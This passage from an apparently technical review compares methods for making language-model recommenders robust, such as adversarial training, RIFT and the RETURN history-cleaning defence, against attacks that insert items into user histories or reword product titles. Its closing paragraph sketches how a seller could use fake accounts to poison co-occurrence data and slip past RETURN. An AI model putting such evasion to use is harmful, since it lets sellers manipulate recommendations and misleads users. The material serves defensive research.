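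The table shows accuracy first with ordinary fine-tuning, then with Less-Learn-Shortcut. DuQM is a set of question pairs designed to test robustness. HANS tests natural language inference with sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading.

| Model | Ordinary question pairs | DuQM | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.2% → 87.9% | 68.0% → 69.2% | 57.7% → 59.3% |
| ERNIE | 87.6% → 88.2% | 70.1% → 71.7% | 62.6% → 64.8% |
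| RoBERTa | 87.6% → 88.5% | 72.9% → 74.2% | 74.3% → 74.9% |

The gains on the two harder tests range from 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. On question matching, accuracy on ordinary pairs also rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so part of the gain on DuQM may reflect general improvement in the model. Accuracy on ordinary inference examples hardly changed, so the gain on HANS is less likely to have that explanation. However, HANS tests reliance on word overlap, while the method mainly targets reliance on individual words.

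The effect depended on how common the cue was. In another inference dataset, only 0.25% of examples contained a biased word, and the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS only from 52.0% to 52.2%. Such a small gain would be expected if the method works by weakening word cues. But Du and colleagues did not repeat the LIME analysis after retraining, so it is an inference that the models relied less on the biased words.

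DuQM and HANS are also fixed sets of questions. Nobody searched for new weaknesses in the retrained models, as a seller with access to a recommender would, and a gain of two points on a fixed test is weak evidence of how such a search would turn out. The choice of model mattered more than the training method. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning scored 74.3% on HANS, 15 points above BERT with Less-Learn-Shortcut, although this RoBERTa model was larger.

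Applying the method to a recommender would be risky because it assumes that a correlation between a single word and a label is always spurious. If people who own a LeapFrog toy often buy another, the word "LeapFrog" in a history is a sign of what they want, and reducing the weight of those examples would teach the model less about those people.

### Training on altered text

Dong and colleagues did attack their models after training. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with adversarial training, which searches for a harmful version x̂ of each training text x and minimises

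−log P(y | x) + β × D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x̂) )

The second term penalises the model for changing its answer when the wording changes. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% for the original review and 60% for the altered one. The divergence is 0.23. The researchers set β to 10 for reviews, so the penalty is 2.3, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.11. The model therefore learns mainly to give both versions the same answer.

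Their own method, RIFT, adds another objective that rewards the model if its internal features for the altered text still match those the original pre-trained model extracts from the unaltered text. RIFT compares these features among texts with the same label, so that the objective does not work against the classification task.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test examples under two synonym attacks, Genetic and then PWWS.

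| Task and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 38.1% / 40.7% | 74.8% / 68.3% | 77.2% / 70.1% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 42.1% / 45.6% | 70.3% / 63.3% | 73.5% / 66.3% |
| Inference, BERT | 40.1% / 19.4% | 75.7% / 72.9% | 77.5% / 74.3% |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 43.4% / 20.4% | 82.6% / 79.9% | 83.5% / 81.1% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 60 points and did not require identifying shortcuts first. Keeping the pre-trained features added another 0.9 to 3.2 points. This gain supports the view that pre-training supplies some robust features, but its size suggests that forgetting them explains only a small part of the vulnerability. Too much retention reduced accuracy, as when tripling the weight of the retention objective from its best value lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews under the Genetic attack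 from 77.2% to 76.2%.

When the researchers put more emphasis on robustness, the model's weights moved further from their pre-trained values, so robustness did not simply come from staying close to them, either.

Adversarial training can also create a new shortcut. If the search for altered texts uses the correct label, the alterations can reveal that label, and the model may learn to read the label from them. Dong and colleagues avoided this by searching for the text that most changes the model's current prediction, whatever the label is.

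### What would adversarial training cost a recommender?

The method would have to search for a harmful alteration of every training example. If that search took ten passes through the model, it alone would take several times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Dong and colleagues say that adversarial fine-tuning also often needs several times as many steps to converge. LoRA would reduce the number of weights to update, but every trial alteration would still have to pass through the full model. Ning and colleagues call adversarial training extremely time-consuming for language-model recommenders, though they did not measure the time it takes.

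Accuracy on unaltered inputs can also fall. Dong and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered reviews and accuracy under attack, although RIFT improved both compared with plain adversarial training.

It is also harder to say which changes a recommender should ignore. Swapping in a synonym rarely changes whether a film review is positive, but replacing "tablet" with "table" in a product title changes what the customer will receive, and "waterproof" may be the reason someone buys a pencil. Penalizing a model for reacting to such words would teach it to overlook useful information. It also would not protect against fluent but false titles, because a recommender should respond to the same words when they are true.

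### An indirect test on recommenders

The experiments described above on CFT, GDRT and the added training tasks measured accuracy, skew or sensitivity to the history, but none tested the retrained recommenders against attacks. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* discusses attacks under robustness and context bias under fairness, but neither discussion includes a study that reduces the bias and then measures how often attacks succeed. The closest method it discusses is LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. This could keep the recommender from learning a planted cue, but it does not target cues in honest purchases.

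Work on detecting attacks does not fill the gap. *GuardAgent* is tested on altered titles that had already raised an item's rank, so its results can show how many of these a detector catches, but not whether one recommender is harder to attack than another.

Ning and colleagues' experiments on P5 test this indirectly, although that was not their purpose. They attacked two versions of P5, one that used sequential item numbers, which can reveal the next purchase, and one that used random numbers. CheatAgent inserted up to three items into each history. The table shows Hit@5, and its last column adds the researchers' own defence, RETURN, which cleans the history before it reaches the recommender.

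| Dataset and numbering | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, with RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, sequential | 0.2116 | 0.0646 | 0.1384 |
| MovieLens 1M, random | 0.1058 | 0.0421 | 0.0929 |
| LastFM, sequential | 0.0404 | 0.0138 | 0.0266 |
| LastFM, random | 0.0128 | 0.0101 | 0.0138 |
| Taobao, sequential | 0.1420 | 0.0863 | 0.1124 |
| Taobao, random | 0.1643 | 0.1012 | 0.1317 |

Without the defence, the attack removed a larger share of the hits under sequential numbering on all three datasets: 69% compared with 60% on MovieLens, 66% compared with 21% on LastFM, and 39% compared with 38% on Taobao. One would expect this pattern if the numbering cue made P5 easier to attack.

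This evidence is weak, however. Scores on LastFM change in steps of about 1/1,090, so the drop with random numbers is probably from 14 hits to 11. The difference on Taobao is negligible. Sequential numbers are also more than a shortcut. Items with neighbouring numbers often come from the same person's history, so the numbers carry real information about what people buy together.

A smaller relative loss does not necessarily mean better recommendations under attack. On MovieLens and LastFM, P5 with sequential numbers still found more correct items after the attack than P5 with random numbers, which was less accurate to begin with and so had less accuracy to lose.

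### Cleaning the history instead of the model

RETURN improves results under attack without changing the recommender's weights, so any shortcut the model has learned remains. It first counts how often pairs of items occur together in other users' histories, separately for each distance between them. For each item in a user's history, it then adds up how strongly the item is linked to the others:

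A(i) = Σⱼ (co-occurrences of i and j at their distance) / (all co-occurrences of i at that distance)

In the paper's example, a tie appears between a skirt and a pair of heels. If other customers never bought ties near either item, the tie gets a score of zero and RETURN deletes it. RETURN replaces items that have low but non-zero scores with ones that fit the rest of the history better. Since nobody knows how many items an attacker has inserted, RETURN makes ten cleaned versions, changing about three or four items in each, and combines the resulting recommendation lists by vote.

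RETURN recovered about half of the hits lost to the attack under sequential numbering on all three datasets, and 80% on MovieLens with random numbering. Much of this benefit may not require co-occurrence data. On MovieLens with sequential numbering, deleting three items at random raised Hit@5 under attack from 0.0646 to 0.0969. Deleting the three items least predictable to a language model raised it to 0.1303, close to RETURN's 0.1384. Telling the recommender to filter out noise did not help.

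Cleaning also removes honest purchases. Ning and colleagues say that RETURN almost maintains performance on unaltered histories, but on MovieLens with sequential numbers it lowered Hit@5 from 0.2116 to 0.1675, a loss of 21%. If a share q of users have altered histories, the average Hit@5 is:

without RETURN: (1 − q) × 0.2116 + q × 0.0646

with RETURN: (1 − q) × 0.1675 + q × 0.1384

The two are equal at q = 0.37, so RETURN improves the average only if more than 37% of histories have been attacked. The threshold is about 18% on MovieLens with random numbers and on LastFM with sequential ones. A platform where attacks are rare would do better to clean only suspicious histories. The Taobao results are unusable here because RETURN reportedly did worse on unaltered histories than on attacked ones, which suggests an error in the published figures.

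RETURN's running time is moderate. A recommendation on LastFM took 0.86 seconds with RETURN, compared with 0.30 seconds when the defence deleted items at random and 1.23 seconds when another language model paraphrased the prompt.

RETURN does not cover the title attacks, because it checks which items are in the user's history and would not notice a reworded title on a product the user has never bought. P-Scanner and the rewriting defence by Zhang and colleagues do check titles, but both had trouble with ordinary words. The RETURN experiments measure whether users still get the right recommendation, not whether a seller can promote a particular product.

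An attacker who knows about RETURN could try to manipulate the co-occurrence counts. Ning and colleagues added noise to 30% of the co-occurrence data on LastFM, and the defence worked as well as before, but the noise did not target a particular item. A seller could use fake accounts to repeatedly buy one product together with popular items, which would make the product look like a normal part of many histories. Where the average item has only about a dozen recorded purchases, a few such accounts might be enough.
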